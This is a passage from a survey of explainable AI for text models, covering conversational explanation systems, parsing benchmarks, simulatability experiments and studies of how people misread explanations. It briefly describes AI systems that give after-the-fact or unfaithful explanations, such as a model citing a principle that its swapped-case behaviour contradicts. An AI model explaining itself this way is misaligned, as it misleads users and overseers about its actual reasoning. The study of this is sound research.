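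A good reply also depends on what the user already knows. Feldhus and colleagues recommend keeping a user model, a running estimate of a person's knowledge and expertise. The idea goes back at least to Alison Cawsey's EDGE system of 1991, but designers have usually had to build such models by hand. LLMCheckup instead lets users choose their own level of expertise. This setting changes its tutorials on what each operation does, but may not change its rationales.

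A fixed level can't capture what happens during a conversation. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) imagine a student who gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times and receives the same correct explanation each time. The student is misreading which term to isolate first, so repeating the steps doesn't help. A human tutor would notice this and try something else, but a parsing benchmark could score all three replies as correct.

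It's also hard to know when an explanation is finished. In the Mediator proposal, the conversation continues until the user is satisfied, but people can be satisfied too early. In another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, a traveller is satisfied with an assistant's reasons for recommending a destination, although the assistant may have come up with those reasons after making the recommendation.

Feldhus and colleagues consider ending the explanation once every alternative outcome has been ruled out, but note that this wouldn't guarantee understanding. They also suggest asking users often, not only at the end, to predict the model's output on unseen texts. For the comedy line, the system could ask what the classifier would predict if "best" became "finest". A wrong guess would show that there is more to explain, but frequent quizzes could become tiresome.

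### CoXQL: high scores and a difficult request

CoXQL is the first dataset of explanation requests for text models. It pairs 1,179 questions with commands and covers 31 intents, including operations for selecting and combining data. Wang and colleagues took some questions from InterroLang and LLMCheckup, wrote others themselves, and used ChatGPT to reword them. They also wrote 112 pairs by hand for testing.

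Matching to the nearest stored question scored 44.25 percent on the test. The best setup, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 93.81 percent using multi-prompt parsing and checks that compare the command with the expected format and the numbers in the user's message. The same model scored 83.19 percent with guided decoding. With multi-prompt parsing but no checks, it scored only 68.14 percent, so much of the improvement came from the checks, which are ordinary code outside the model.

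The request "Top 3 important features for id 3!" shows how strict the scoring is. The paper lists 21 commands for it, from seven models with three parsing methods each. All 21 are wrong, although every one selects review 3 and asks for feature attribution. With guided decoding, the models correctly limited the answer to three words but specified LIME or attention instead of the default. With the other two methods, they mostly kept the default but asked for scores for all words.

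Scores for all words would include the three requested, so the reply would be longer than necessary but not misleading. An unrequested switch to LIME, however, could change which three words appear. Exact match would score both errors zero, the same as a command to delete the review from the training data. The researchers chose this request to illustrate a weakness, so it doesn't show how often parsers fail on slots.

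### Other languages and pasted text

CoXQL is entirely in English, and its users can ask only about texts already in a dataset. *Multilingual Datasets for Custom Input Extraction and Explanation Requests Parsing* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2025) addresses both limits. MultiCoXQL translates CoXQL into German, Chinese, Russian and Telugu, and native speakers reviewed and corrected the translations. Compass covers 11 intents in English and the same four languages, and tests whether a system can find the text that a user has pasted into a question. For example, in "Why is 'the year 's best and most unpredictable comedy' positive?", the system has to extract exactly the quoted words.

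The researchers also combined multi-prompt parsing with guided decoding. The model first chooses from a shortlist of likely operations, then fills in the details while a grammar restricts its output. The table below shows results for simple matching, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, and a much smaller multilingual BERT that they trained on Compass. All figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of given answers that were right with the share of right answers that were found.

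| Language | Requests: nearest stored question | Requests: Qwen, multi-prompt with checks | Requests: Qwen, combined method | Pasted text: Qwen | Pasted text: trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.25 | 94.69 | 88.50 | 89.09 | 85.11 |
| German | 40.71 | 48.67 | 77.88 | 77.27 | 79.35 |
| Chinese | 44.25 | 57.52 | 88.50 | 45.45 | 92.99 |
| Russian | 42.48 | 64.60 | 85.84 | 86.36 | 83.65 |
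| Telugu | 25.66 | 42.48 | 77.88 | 36.36 | 85.16 |

The method that did best in English lost 30 to 52 points in the other languages, although the requests and correct commands were the same. A high English score is weak evidence of how well the same parser will work for German or Telugu speakers. The combined method recovered most of the loss but scored slightly lower in English.

Errors in extracting pasted text can be harder to notice than errors in choosing the operation. The language models sometimes took only part of the text or substituted words that weren't in it. If a system dropped "not" from a review, it could run the right operation but explain the prediction for a different text from the one the user pasted.

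### Letting the model call the tools

Newer systems use function calling. The developer gives a language model a description of each available function and its inputs, and the model responds with a structured request to run one. Feldhus and colleagues proposed a similar approach for InterroLang in 2023 so that a language model could manage the whole dialogue. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) uses function calling to explain models of energy consumption and describes this method as more predictable than LLMCheckup's chain of prompts.

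*SimXAI* keeps the existing explanation methods and replaces only the part that handles the conversation. In a user study, this significantly improved task performance and people's ratings of the interaction compared with a traditional agent. The paper also notes that a reply can accurately report a tool's output even when that output is incomplete or misleading.

The parsers in the benchmarks ran on models far weaker than today's, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. A current model would probably parse "Top 3 important features for id 3!" with little trouble. But a better parser can't run a method that the developer hasn't provided, and it can't settle which answer to an ambiguous question is right.

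### What exact match hides

The correct command for an ambiguous question depends partly on convention. The Mediator proposal matches a question about what change to a phrase would "flip the prediction" to an adversarial example, while InterroLang and CoXQL match questions about flipping a prediction to a counterfactual. Nils Feldhus and Sebastian Möller worked on all three. A parser that followed Mediator's convention would lose points on CoXQL, even though the user's words fit both conventions.

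General questions have the same problem. CoXQL labels "Why do you predict instance 2451?" as a request for feature attribution. The question bank's design guide also allows rules or similar examples for "why" questions, and the person asking may want to know why the model chose this class over another. CoXQL accepts only one command per question, so a parser that asked "Do you want the important words or a comparison with another class?" would score zero on that question. The three CoXQL annotators agreed closely (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), which shows that the labels are consistent. But the annotators also helped write the paper and worked from a table of available operations, so users might choose different explanations.

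Most of the questions also came from people who knew what the systems could do. A user without that knowledge is unlikely to type "Show the most influential important data instance for id 912." InterroLang's test questions are closer to real use, but the participants were research assistants with backgrounds in computer science or computational linguistics. TalkToModel's designers report that its grammar covers 30 of 31 core questions from the question bank. This means they could write a command for each of those 30, but it doesn't show whether users would find the results a good answer.

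Even a correctly parsed question can get a poor answer. InterroLang's counterfactual operation uses Polyjuice, which often failed to find any edit that changed the prediction. InterroLang's rationales come from a separate language model that is given only the text and the predicted label, so they may cite reasons the classifier never used.

The gap is widest for training examples. Feldhus and colleagues found that influence functions required too much computation, so InterroLang retrieves the training texts closest in meaning to the input. It measures similarity with a separate sentence model and doesn't use the classifier. It would therefore return the same list for two classifiers trained on the same reviews, even if one had learned from the praise and the other from an accidental pattern such as a rating at the end.

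CoXQL includes a command for influential examples, but no existing system could run it when the dataset came out. Wang and colleagues suggest using TracIn and warn that it takes a lot of computation for large language models. A parser could get a perfect score for recognising a request that the system could not fulfil. An accurate reply would offer similar texts and state that they may not have influenced the prediction. The system would then correct a likely misreading as well as choose an explanation.

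## Prediction experiments: which explanations help people anticipate the model

A system can recognise a user's request and run the right method without helping the user predict what the model will do. Researchers test whether explanations help by asking people, or other language models, to make such predictions. These experiments measure simulatability, which can be high even when an explanation misdescribes how the model works.

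### Guessing the same text or a changed one

In forward simulation, a person sees a text with its explanation and guesses the model's prediction. Someone who sees "best" and "unpredictable" highlighted in the comedy line would probably guess "positive". In counterfactual simulation, the person already knows the model's prediction for the comedy line and guesses its prediction for a different text, such as the same line with "finest" in place of "best".

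Counterfactual simulation is closer to what users need, because they can normally read the prediction for the original text. It is also harder. In the invented example, the highlights don't show that "finest" turns the prediction negative.

Both tests need a comparison without the explanation. Most readers would guess "positive" for the comedy line with no help at all, so the useful figure is the gain:

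$$\text{gain} = \text{acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{acc}_{\text{without}}$$

If people already guess well, the gain can't be large. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides it by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

A rise from 70 to 79 percent is a gain of 9 points, or 30 percent of the possible improvement.

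### When the explanation gives the answer away

"The review is positive because unpredictable comedies are funny" and "The review is positive because it is Tuesday" both reveal the model's prediction. This problem, called label leakage, makes a worthless explanation look useful in forward simulation, where people try to predict the model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), for example, showed users the predicted output along with the words LIME had chosen and their weights. Because an explanation in that form includes the output, researchers can test it only by asking users to predict the output for a different text.

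Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that corrects for leakage. A guesser first sees the explanation without the text. If that is enough to guess the model's output, the explanation counts as leaking. The score is the average of the gain for leaking explanations and the gain for the rest, with equal weight for each group:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{not leaking}}\right)$$

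Suppose 80 out of 100 explanations leak.

| Explanations | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 leaking | 48 (60%) | 76 (95%) | +35 points |
| 20 not leaking | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 points |
| All 100 | 60 (60%) | 86 (86%) | +26 points |

The adjusted score is only 12.5, compared with an unadjusted gain of 26 points, because the explanations that didn't reveal the answer made guesses worse.

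The adjustment can't distinguish empty explanations from good ones that happen to reveal the prediction. If the word "awful" decided a prediction, a faithful explanation has to mention it, and anyone who reads it will guess "negative". Counterfactual simulation avoids this problem because the guesser already knows the original prediction. However, an explanation can still include facts that help the guesser with the new text but reveal nothing about the model.

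### InterroLang: ratings and guesses

InterroLang, the dialogue system for text classifiers, offers most of the explanations in the taxonomy, so its two user studies come close to a direct comparison. In one, Feldhus and colleagues had ten students try the system, and the students gave each response a positive or negative rating. In the other, six people guessed the classifiers' predictions and marked which explanations had helped.

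| Explanation | Rated helpful while exploring | Marked helpful while guessing | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | 62.5% | 68.4% | 94.7% |
| Important words | 42.3% | 82.9% | 91.4% |
| Important sentences | not listed separately | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Similar training texts | 45.6% | 61.5% | 88.5% |
| Counterfactual | 27.0% | 25.0% | 85.0% |
| Adversarial example | 40.0% | 56.0% | 84.0% |

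While exploring, the students preferred other kinds of responses over most of these. They rated descriptions of the dataset helpful 87 percent of the time and summaries of the model's mistakes 69 percent of the time. Such responses answer questions about data and performance, and the taxonomy has no method for those questions.

Explanations that highlight important words did much better when people had to guess the model's prediction. Three highlighted words are useful evidence for someone choosing a label, even if they may mean little to someone who is only browsing, so ratings given without a task may undervalue these explanations.

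The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence than they appear to be in the table. Four of the six guessers had co-written the paper. Each person received nine texts, three per classifier, and saw the explanations for a text in random order. After each explanation, they could guess or ask for the next. They saw about four explanations on average, and their guess counted towards the accuracy of every type they had seen. If someone saw a counterfactual, an adversarial example and a rationale before guessing correctly, the guess counted as correct for all three.

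There were at most 54 guesses in total. The figure for important words corresponds to 32 correct guesses out of 35, so one more error would have lowered it by almost 3 points.

The study also had no condition without explanations, and participants could read the texts. The yes-or-no model was right 72 percent of the time and the hate speech model 81 percent, so a reader who ignored the explanations and always gave the true label would have matched those models about that often. The explanations therefore can't be credited with all of the 84 to 95 percent accuracy.

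Forward simulation also favours some kinds of explanation. A language model wrote InterroLang's rationales after receiving the classifier's prediction, so each rationale supported the answer that participants had to guess. An adversarial example mainly shows what the classifier does with a different text, which participants didn't have to predict. The counterfactuals were also at a disadvantage because Polyjuice often failed to change the prediction. Their low scores are weak evidence about how well a working counterfactual would help someone predict the model's response to an edit.

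Feldhus and colleagues state that the predicted label was hidden from participants, but a sample conversation in the paper shows it. The reply to a request for an adversarial example begins with the original label and a confidence of 98.965 percent, and the counterfactual reply ends by naming the old and new labels. Participants probably saw versions without these lines, since they would rarely have guessed wrong if they could read the answer.

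The study can't show that people predict a model more reliably from a dialogue than from a single explanation, although the researchers conclude that they do. Participants usually asked for several explanations before guessing, but they decided when to stop, and no group had to guess after just one. Some explanations may have created false confidence. When participants marked a counterfactual as helpful, they guessed correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for all counterfactuals.

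### Word scores put into sentences

A dialogue system has to turn word scores into sentences, and the wording could affect how well people understand the scores. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Saliency Map Verbalization* with ten people who had studied computational linguistics. The participants guessed the predictions of two BERT classifiers, one for film reviews and one for sorting news into four topics.

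Most of the explanations presented the same Integrated Gradients scores in different ways. A heatmap coloured the words by score, a program inserted the top words into fixed sentences, and GPT-3.5 wrote a free-form explanation from the scores. For film reviews, the researchers also included passages selected by a separately trained model. Seven people judged each text.

| Presentation | Reviews: all | Reviews: classifier wrong | News: all | News: classifier wrong |
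|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 74.5% | 79.8% | 70.2% |
| Selected passages | 85.9% | 58.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Fixed sentences | 87.5% | 63.9% | 79.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-3.5 text | 94.1% | 84.7% | 77.6% | 64.5% |

People guessed slightly better with heatmaps than with fixed sentences, so writing an explanation in sentences did not help by itself. Their guesses were best with the GPT-3.5 text for reviews and worst with it for news, yet they rated it the most helpful in both tasks, at 5.8 and 5.6 out of 7. Even when they guessed a news topic wrongly, they rated this text 5.1 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.1 for heatmaps and 3.9 for fixed sentences.

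GPT-3.5 also received the predicted label, so the researchers removed words such as "finance" and "technology" from its explanations. This stopped the most obvious leaks, but a phrase such as "the reviewer enjoyed these aspects of the movie" still reveals that the prediction is positive. The explanations could also misreport the input, as when GPT-3.5 changed "good premise" to "bad premise" in one case.

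Every presentation did worse when the classifier was wrong. The researchers deliberately included many such cases, about a quarter of the reviews and nearly half of the news stories. They attribute the drop to belief bias: people who have already judged a text are hard to convince that a model classified it differently. Users need explanations most in these cases, and a study with few of them would have hidden the problem.

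### A comparison with a language model as the guesser

Language models can easily make thousands of predictions, which allows larger comparisons. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They built 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. They gave GPT-5-mini the first question and a smaller model's answer, with or without an explanation of that answer, and had it predict the same model's answer to the second question.

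The researchers call the second question a counterfactual, but it is another question about the passage, not a minimal edit. In one pair, the first question asks what the Islamic State proclaimed itself in 2015. This question has no answer because the passage gives the year as 2014. The second asks what type of group the Islamic State is. A perfect account of why the model answered the first question might not help people predict its response to the second.

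The table gives the gain in exact matches, in percentage points, across the three models.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
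| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The rewritten attributions used the same evidence as the quoted ones, but most of the gain disappeared. One example suggests that this happened because rewriting removes facts that a second question might be about. For a question about who patented an engine in 1805, the quoted sentence also mentions a method invented in 1804 to reduce heating and cooling. The rewritten version explains the first answer more neatly, but it keeps only Arthur Woolf and his patent. The single most important word, "Arthur", contains even less information.

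### Information about the model or about the task

An explanation might help a guesser by revealing how the model behaves or by supplying facts needed to answer the question. The facts may have mattered a great deal in Hong and Roth's experiment. They describe giving the guesser the passage, but the prompts printed in the paper contain only the questions, the answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, the guesser, GPT-5-mini, predicted answers without the passage, and any explanation that quoted the passage gave it an advantage.

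One of their examples fits this reading. For a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, GPT-5-mini first predicted the answer "1890". The chain of thought then showed that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263, and GPT-5-mini correctly changed its prediction to "no answer".

The choice of sentence mattered. For Llama, quoting a random sentence from the passage raised exact matches by 4.5 points, while quoting the most important one raised them by 16.9. Still, a sentence that is important for one question may also contain useful facts for another.

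Hong and Roth also gave GPT-5-mini one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict a different model's answers. The gain should have largely disappeared if it came from information about the model that wrote the chain of thought.

| Author of the chain of thought | Gain in predicting Llama | Gain in predicting Mistral | Gain in predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
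| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Each model's own reasoning worked best for predicting that model, though often by a small margin. Predictions improved by an average of 21.5 points with the model's own reasoning and 19.6 points with another model's, about nine-tenths as much. On a looser measure that counts overlapping words, Mistral's reasoning was slightly better than Qwen's for predicting Qwen.

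*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a similar pattern on a different task. Its 18 models, which included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then guessed what each model would answer for a person who differed in one or two details. Seeing the model's explanation raised their accuracy by 4 to 11 points. When the researchers swapped in explanations from other model families that had given the same answer, the normalised gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 percent for Gemma 3 models. Explanations seem to contain some information that only the model can supply, but most of their predictive value comes from reasoning that another model could have written.

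A further experiment gives some evidence that chains of thought do more than supply facts. Hong and Roth trained a small student model to imitate a larger model's answers, either from the answers alone or from answers with explanations. During testing, the student received the passage but no explanation. Compared with training on answers alone, adding quoted sentences changed exact matches by between −1.0 and 0.2 points, so their earlier benefit disappeared. Adding chains of thought raised exact matches by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. The student may have learned something about how those models answer, or only to read passages more carefully.

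### Where people and language models agree

People gain much less from explanations than language models appear to. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, an earlier 2026 study by the same two researchers, 28 students predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The students predicted first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for part of either increase.

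Explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points on average when GPT-4.1 was the guesser, and by about 31 points for the weaker GPT-3.5. But these models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people always had to choose. In one typical set of questions, explanations increased the share that GPT-4.1 attempted from 77 to 92 percent and its overall accuracy from 66 to 81 percent. Among the questions it attempted, accuracy rose only from 86 to 88 percent. The explanations mostly led it to guess more often, and the remaining 2-point gain is about the same as the gain for people.

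People and language models can have similar average accuracy but make different predictions. On the questions that both answered, they made the same prediction only about 60 percent of the time, with or without explanations, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Follow-up questions that spelled out relevant background were among the easiest for both. People predicted 82 percent of these correctly with explanations, and GPT-4.1 predicted 83 percent correctly with GPT-4's chains of thought.

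People had the most trouble predicting the model's answer when a follow-up question changed a condition. In one example, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace bowling pins, citing their purpose, shape and weight and the damage they would suffer. The follow-up asked about Oscars modified to have a pin's size, shape and weight. The explanation didn't show which of its reasons were decisive, so a reader couldn't tell whether removing some of them would change the answer. On questions of this type, people scored 36 percent without explanations and 40 percent with them, both below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

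Convincing explanations can mislead both kinds of guesser. One student read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would judge police officers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 6 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five guessers to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

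Agreement also depends on the task. Feldhus and colleagues trained T5-large, an older language model, to guess two BERT classifiers' predictions from verbalised word scores. For news, both T5 and people did worst with the GPT-3.5 text. For film reviews, people did best with it but T5 did worst, scoring 81 percent compared with 94 percent for fixed sentences. This comparison may be unfair to GPT-3.5. T5's scores with the GPT-3.5 text are exact fractions of 80 reviews and 120 news stories, which suggests it was tested only on the sets chosen for the human study. Its scores with fixed sentences don't fit those fractions. T5 therefore probably faced a higher share of the classifiers' mistakes when it read the GPT-3.5 text.

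How much an explanation helps can vary even between two language models. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1 for the Llama explanations, chains of thought still helped most, with a gain of 17.9 points, and single words still didn't help. But the gain from quoting the most important sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points. In the earlier study, GPT-4.1 gained slightly less from chains of thought (14.9 points) than from rationales written after the answer (15.6). Those questions came without a passage, so there was no text for a chain of thought to quote.

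## Comprehension experiments: what people wrongly read into an explanation

People can predict a model's output correctly and still draw a false conclusion from an explanation of it. Someone who learns that "best" and "unpredictable" mattered most for the comedy line may correctly guess "positive" but wrongly conclude that deleting either word would make the prediction negative. In comprehension experiments, researchers look for such errors by comparing what people infer from an explanation with its explanatory scope, the set of conclusions it validly supports.

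In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about three kinds of explanation and then tested a remedy on 316 people. Their model scored applications for a higher credit limit using six numerical features, such as the percentage of payments made on time. It did not process text, so we can only infer whether the results apply to text classifiers.

### Four questions about one credit score

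The nine interviewees had no formal training in machine learning, but all had applied for a credit card. They looked at the case of an applicant called Alex, whose score of 31 fell short of the 50 needed for approval. They saw three explanations, one at a time:

- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of SHAP values, showing how much each feature had raised or lowered Alex's score.
- **Counterfactual:** the smallest set of changes that would lead to a different outcome.
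- **Curves:** one line per feature, showing how Alex's score would change as that feature varied and the other five stayed fixed.

For each explanation, the nine interviewees answered the same four questions using only what was in front of them. The table shows which questions each explanation can answer. The numbers in brackets show how many interviewees drew a conclusion that the explanation didn't support.

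| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact? | Yes | No (7) | No (9) |
| Did a feature's current value raise or lower the score? | Yes | No (4) | No (6) |
| Would increasing a feature raise or lower the score? | No (4) | No (1) | Yes |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | No (3) | Yes | Yes |

People generally read an answer correctly when the explanation contained it. When it didn't, they rarely noticed and instead made an assumption about how the explanation worked.

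Seven people assumed that the features changed in the counterfactual were the most important ones. But a counterfactual search is designed to find a small change that alters the outcome. The result may not include a feature that took many points off Alex's score if improving that feature would require a large change.

One interviewee reasoned from the bar chart that three features had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". But a feature such as the percentage of available credit already used might lower a score because its value is too high. With the curves, all nine judged importance from the shape or steepness of the lines. A steep line means that changing the feature would have a large effect, but the feature may have contributed almost nothing to the 31 if Alex's current value is about average. All nine also assumed that Alex's curves would apply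 to other applicants.

The table's "yes" for answering the last question from the curves is too generous. People answered it by adding up the effects of changing several features, which Xuan and colleagues count as supported. Each curve keeps the other features fixed, so the sum can be wrong when features interact, as "not" and "bad" do in "not bad". Their later trial avoided this problem by asking only about changes to a single feature.

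The researchers call such explanations "leaky", a term they adapt from software engineering. A leaky explanation hides details for simplicity, which works until someone needs them to tell what the explanation implies.

### Why more explanations did not correct the errors

The interviewees then saw all three explanations on one dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions. Many still relied on a single favourite explanation for every question. One person worked out the most important features from the curves, then used the bar chart to confirm the result. The two seemed to agree, so this person became more confident in a method that doesn't work. Another found the bar chart confusing and ignored it.

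In the last stage, they used a chatbot that, like the dialogue systems described earlier, matched each question to a suitable method and ran it. It gave people the right information but didn't tell them why their first explanation couldn't provide it. One interviewee read the feature importance chart and still believed that features were important because they appeared in the counterfactual. Another insisted on using the curves to rank features.

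Nine interviews can show how such errors arise but not how common they are. The interviewees had also just defended their answers aloud, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds.

### Saying why an explanation cannot answer

Xuan and colleagues based their remedy on research into misconceptions. People are more likely to give up a false belief if a text names the belief, explains why it is wrong and offers a correct alternative than if it only gives the correct information. Their system, Explanation Navigator, applies this to each question a user asks:

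1. A language model works out what the user wants to know.
2. It compares this with a written description of the explanation on the screen, covering its purpose, how it works and what doesn't follow from it.
3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the system tells the user why.
4. It then runs a method that can answer and shows the result while the original explanation stays visible.

Suppose a user looking at a curve asks which feature mattered most. The system replies that the curve shows how the score changes when one feature varies and the rest stay fixed, so it can't be used to rank the features by their effect on the current score. The system then shows the feature importance chart. If the explanation on the screen already contains the answer, the system answers directly.

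The system still makes ordinary routing errors. When the researchers checked 100 questions from the trial, it had chosen a suitable tool for 83.

### The trial

Each of the 316 participants saw either feature importance or curves. For each type of explanation, one group saw it with a short description and no chatbot. A second group used a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits but never supplied another explanation, and a third used the full system. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

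Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without a chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to four of them. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Explanation alone | Limits stated | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature importance, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
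| Feature importance, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| Curves, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People given only the explanation recognised fewer than a third of the unanswerable questions. Stating the limits helped, and adding a suitable explanation helped more. People who had used the full system still got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

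The overall figures for feature importance don't quite match the separate figures for answerable and unanswerable questions. The weighted average of those separate figures is 44.3 percent for the explanation alone and 71.6 percent for the full system. The gain is about 27 points with either set of figures.

Some of the wrong answers may come from common sense rather than from misreading the explanation. For example, a person might say that paying on time more often would raise a score because they already believed it, whatever the chart showed. Participants were asked to answer based only on the explanation, but they may have also used what they already believed. The interviews are better evidence of misreading because people explained how they had reached their answers.

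### Did people simply learn to answer "cannot tell"?

Someone who answered "cannot tell" to every question would score 60 percent overall, higher than either group without a chatbot. The improvement could therefore come from people becoming more cautious without understanding the explanations any better. If so, they should have done worse on the answerable questions, where "cannot tell" is wrong.

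For feature importance, people's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 67.6 to 80.4 percent with the full system, so they had become better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

For curves, Xuan and colleagues report that the full system raised scores on answerable questions by 13.4 points. This fits the other figures, which imply a rise from about 76 to 89 percent. By the same calculation, the group told only about limits scored about 72 percent, slightly below the group with no chatbot. Some people in that group may have become too cautious. But the 17-point gap between the two chatbot groups is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that they did not differ significantly on these questions, so one of the published figures may be wrong.

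Some of the chatbot groups' improvement may come from their instructions and the extra time they spent. Their instructions were to find out what the explanation could and could not show, and included suggested questions about its limits. They also took about 16 minutes to complete the study, compared with 10 for the group without a chatbot.

The comparison between the two chatbot groups is fairer, because they had the same instructions and took about the same time. On unanswerable questions, the group with the full system scored higher than the group given only the statement of limits, by 16 points for feature importance and 26 for curves. No group used a chatbot that supplied a suitable explanation without stating limits. The trial therefore can't show how much the statement of limits adds to ordinary routing, and the evidence that routing alone is not enough comes only from the nine interviews.

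### Counterfactuals in a larger study

An earlier experiment included counterfactuals, which the trial left out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a disease from medical measurements. The models were simple enough that the researchers could be certain every explanation was faithful. Participants judged statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer.

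Only 39 percent of participants recognised that a counterfactual doesn't show how important the changed features are. Guessing among the three options would give 33 percent. Yet participants did significantly better on this question than on the equivalent questions for the other three kinds of explanation.

People still read too much into explanations that were easier to understand. For a chart of how the prediction changes as two features vary, 85 percent correctly judged what it showed. For counterfactuals, 53 percent did, but people were more likely to recognise a counterfactual's limits than the chart's.

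### The same error with a film review

The definition of a counterfactual is much the same for text, so readers can make the same mistake of inferring that the words changed are the most important ones. Suppose a classifier gives each word a score, adds the scores and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. All the scores here are invented, and words that aren't listed score zero.

| Original word | Score | Word after the edit | Score |
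|---|---|---|---|
| comedy | +1.5 | comedy | +1.5 |
| best | +0.4 | worst | −1.2 |
| unpredictable | +0.4 | predictable | −1.3 |
| **Total** | **+2.3** | **Total** | **−1.0** |

The edit lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.91 to 0.27. The counterfactual changes both words because replacing only one would leave the total at 0.7 or 0.6, which is too high to change the prediction. "Comedy" contributed almost twice as much as "best" and "unpredictable" together, but a user who reasoned like the seven interviewees would conclude that those two words mattered most. The prediction changes because "worst" and "predictable" count heavily against a film, although "best" and "unpredictable" counted only slightly in its favour.

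A user who made this mistake and looked only at the changed words would miss a real fault, which is that the classifier favours comedies. A system that followed the four steps would explain that the edit shows one way to make the prediction negative, but not how much each original word contributed. It would then show the word scores, with "comedy" at the top.

The opposite inference also fails, as the "not bad" example showed, because a word's score doesn't determine what would happen without it. The curves are harder to apply to text, because a word can't increase along a scale.

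Examples from existing systems may encourage people to confuse a word's importance with its power to flip a prediction. Feldhus and colleagues illustrate InterroLang's operations with an abusive post, and the same three insults answer both which words are most important and how to flip the prediction. The sample replies for the comedy line also name "best" and "unpredictable" in both answers. The two answers can coincide, but a user who always saw them match would have little reason to think the questions differ.

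Researchers make a similar inference. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) recommends changing as little as possible "to highlight the small number of significant input features" behind the output. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) shows a language model a counterfactual, then prompts it to reconsider its choice of the three most important words in a customer review.

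The inference is sometimes a good guess. In an image experiment from *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), 29 participants concluded that the background was irrelevant because they saw no change in it across the counterfactuals. Measurements showed that the features relevant to the model changed the most. A changed word is therefore a reasonable clue about what the model uses, but it doesn't establish how words rank in importance.

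### Misread highlights

Experiments on how people misread explanations of text have looked at highlighted words and written explanations. None of those described below asked people to interpret a text counterfactual, so it is unknown how often readers would make the error in the film example.

People can misjudge an explanation even when it contains the answer. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people review sentences in which a darker colour meant a more important word. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model. The colours were random, so only the colour should have affected the ratings.

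Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings, but they also rose with word length up to about eight letters, and were higher in short sentences and for words that expressed strong feelings. Participants were partly rating how important a word would have been to them. One gave a strongly coloured full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why punctuation would matter. Showing the scores as bars instead of colours removed the effect of word length.

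*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found that the highlight colour of one word, such as "New", can change how important the word next to it, such as "York", seems to readers. The pattern differed between random scores and real SHAP scores, so a single correction may not work for both.

Another experiment tested whether highlights help people change a prediction. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had 173 people edit hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident that a review was genuine or fake. Participants could see the effect of each edit immediately, but had to leave the experience the review described unchanged.

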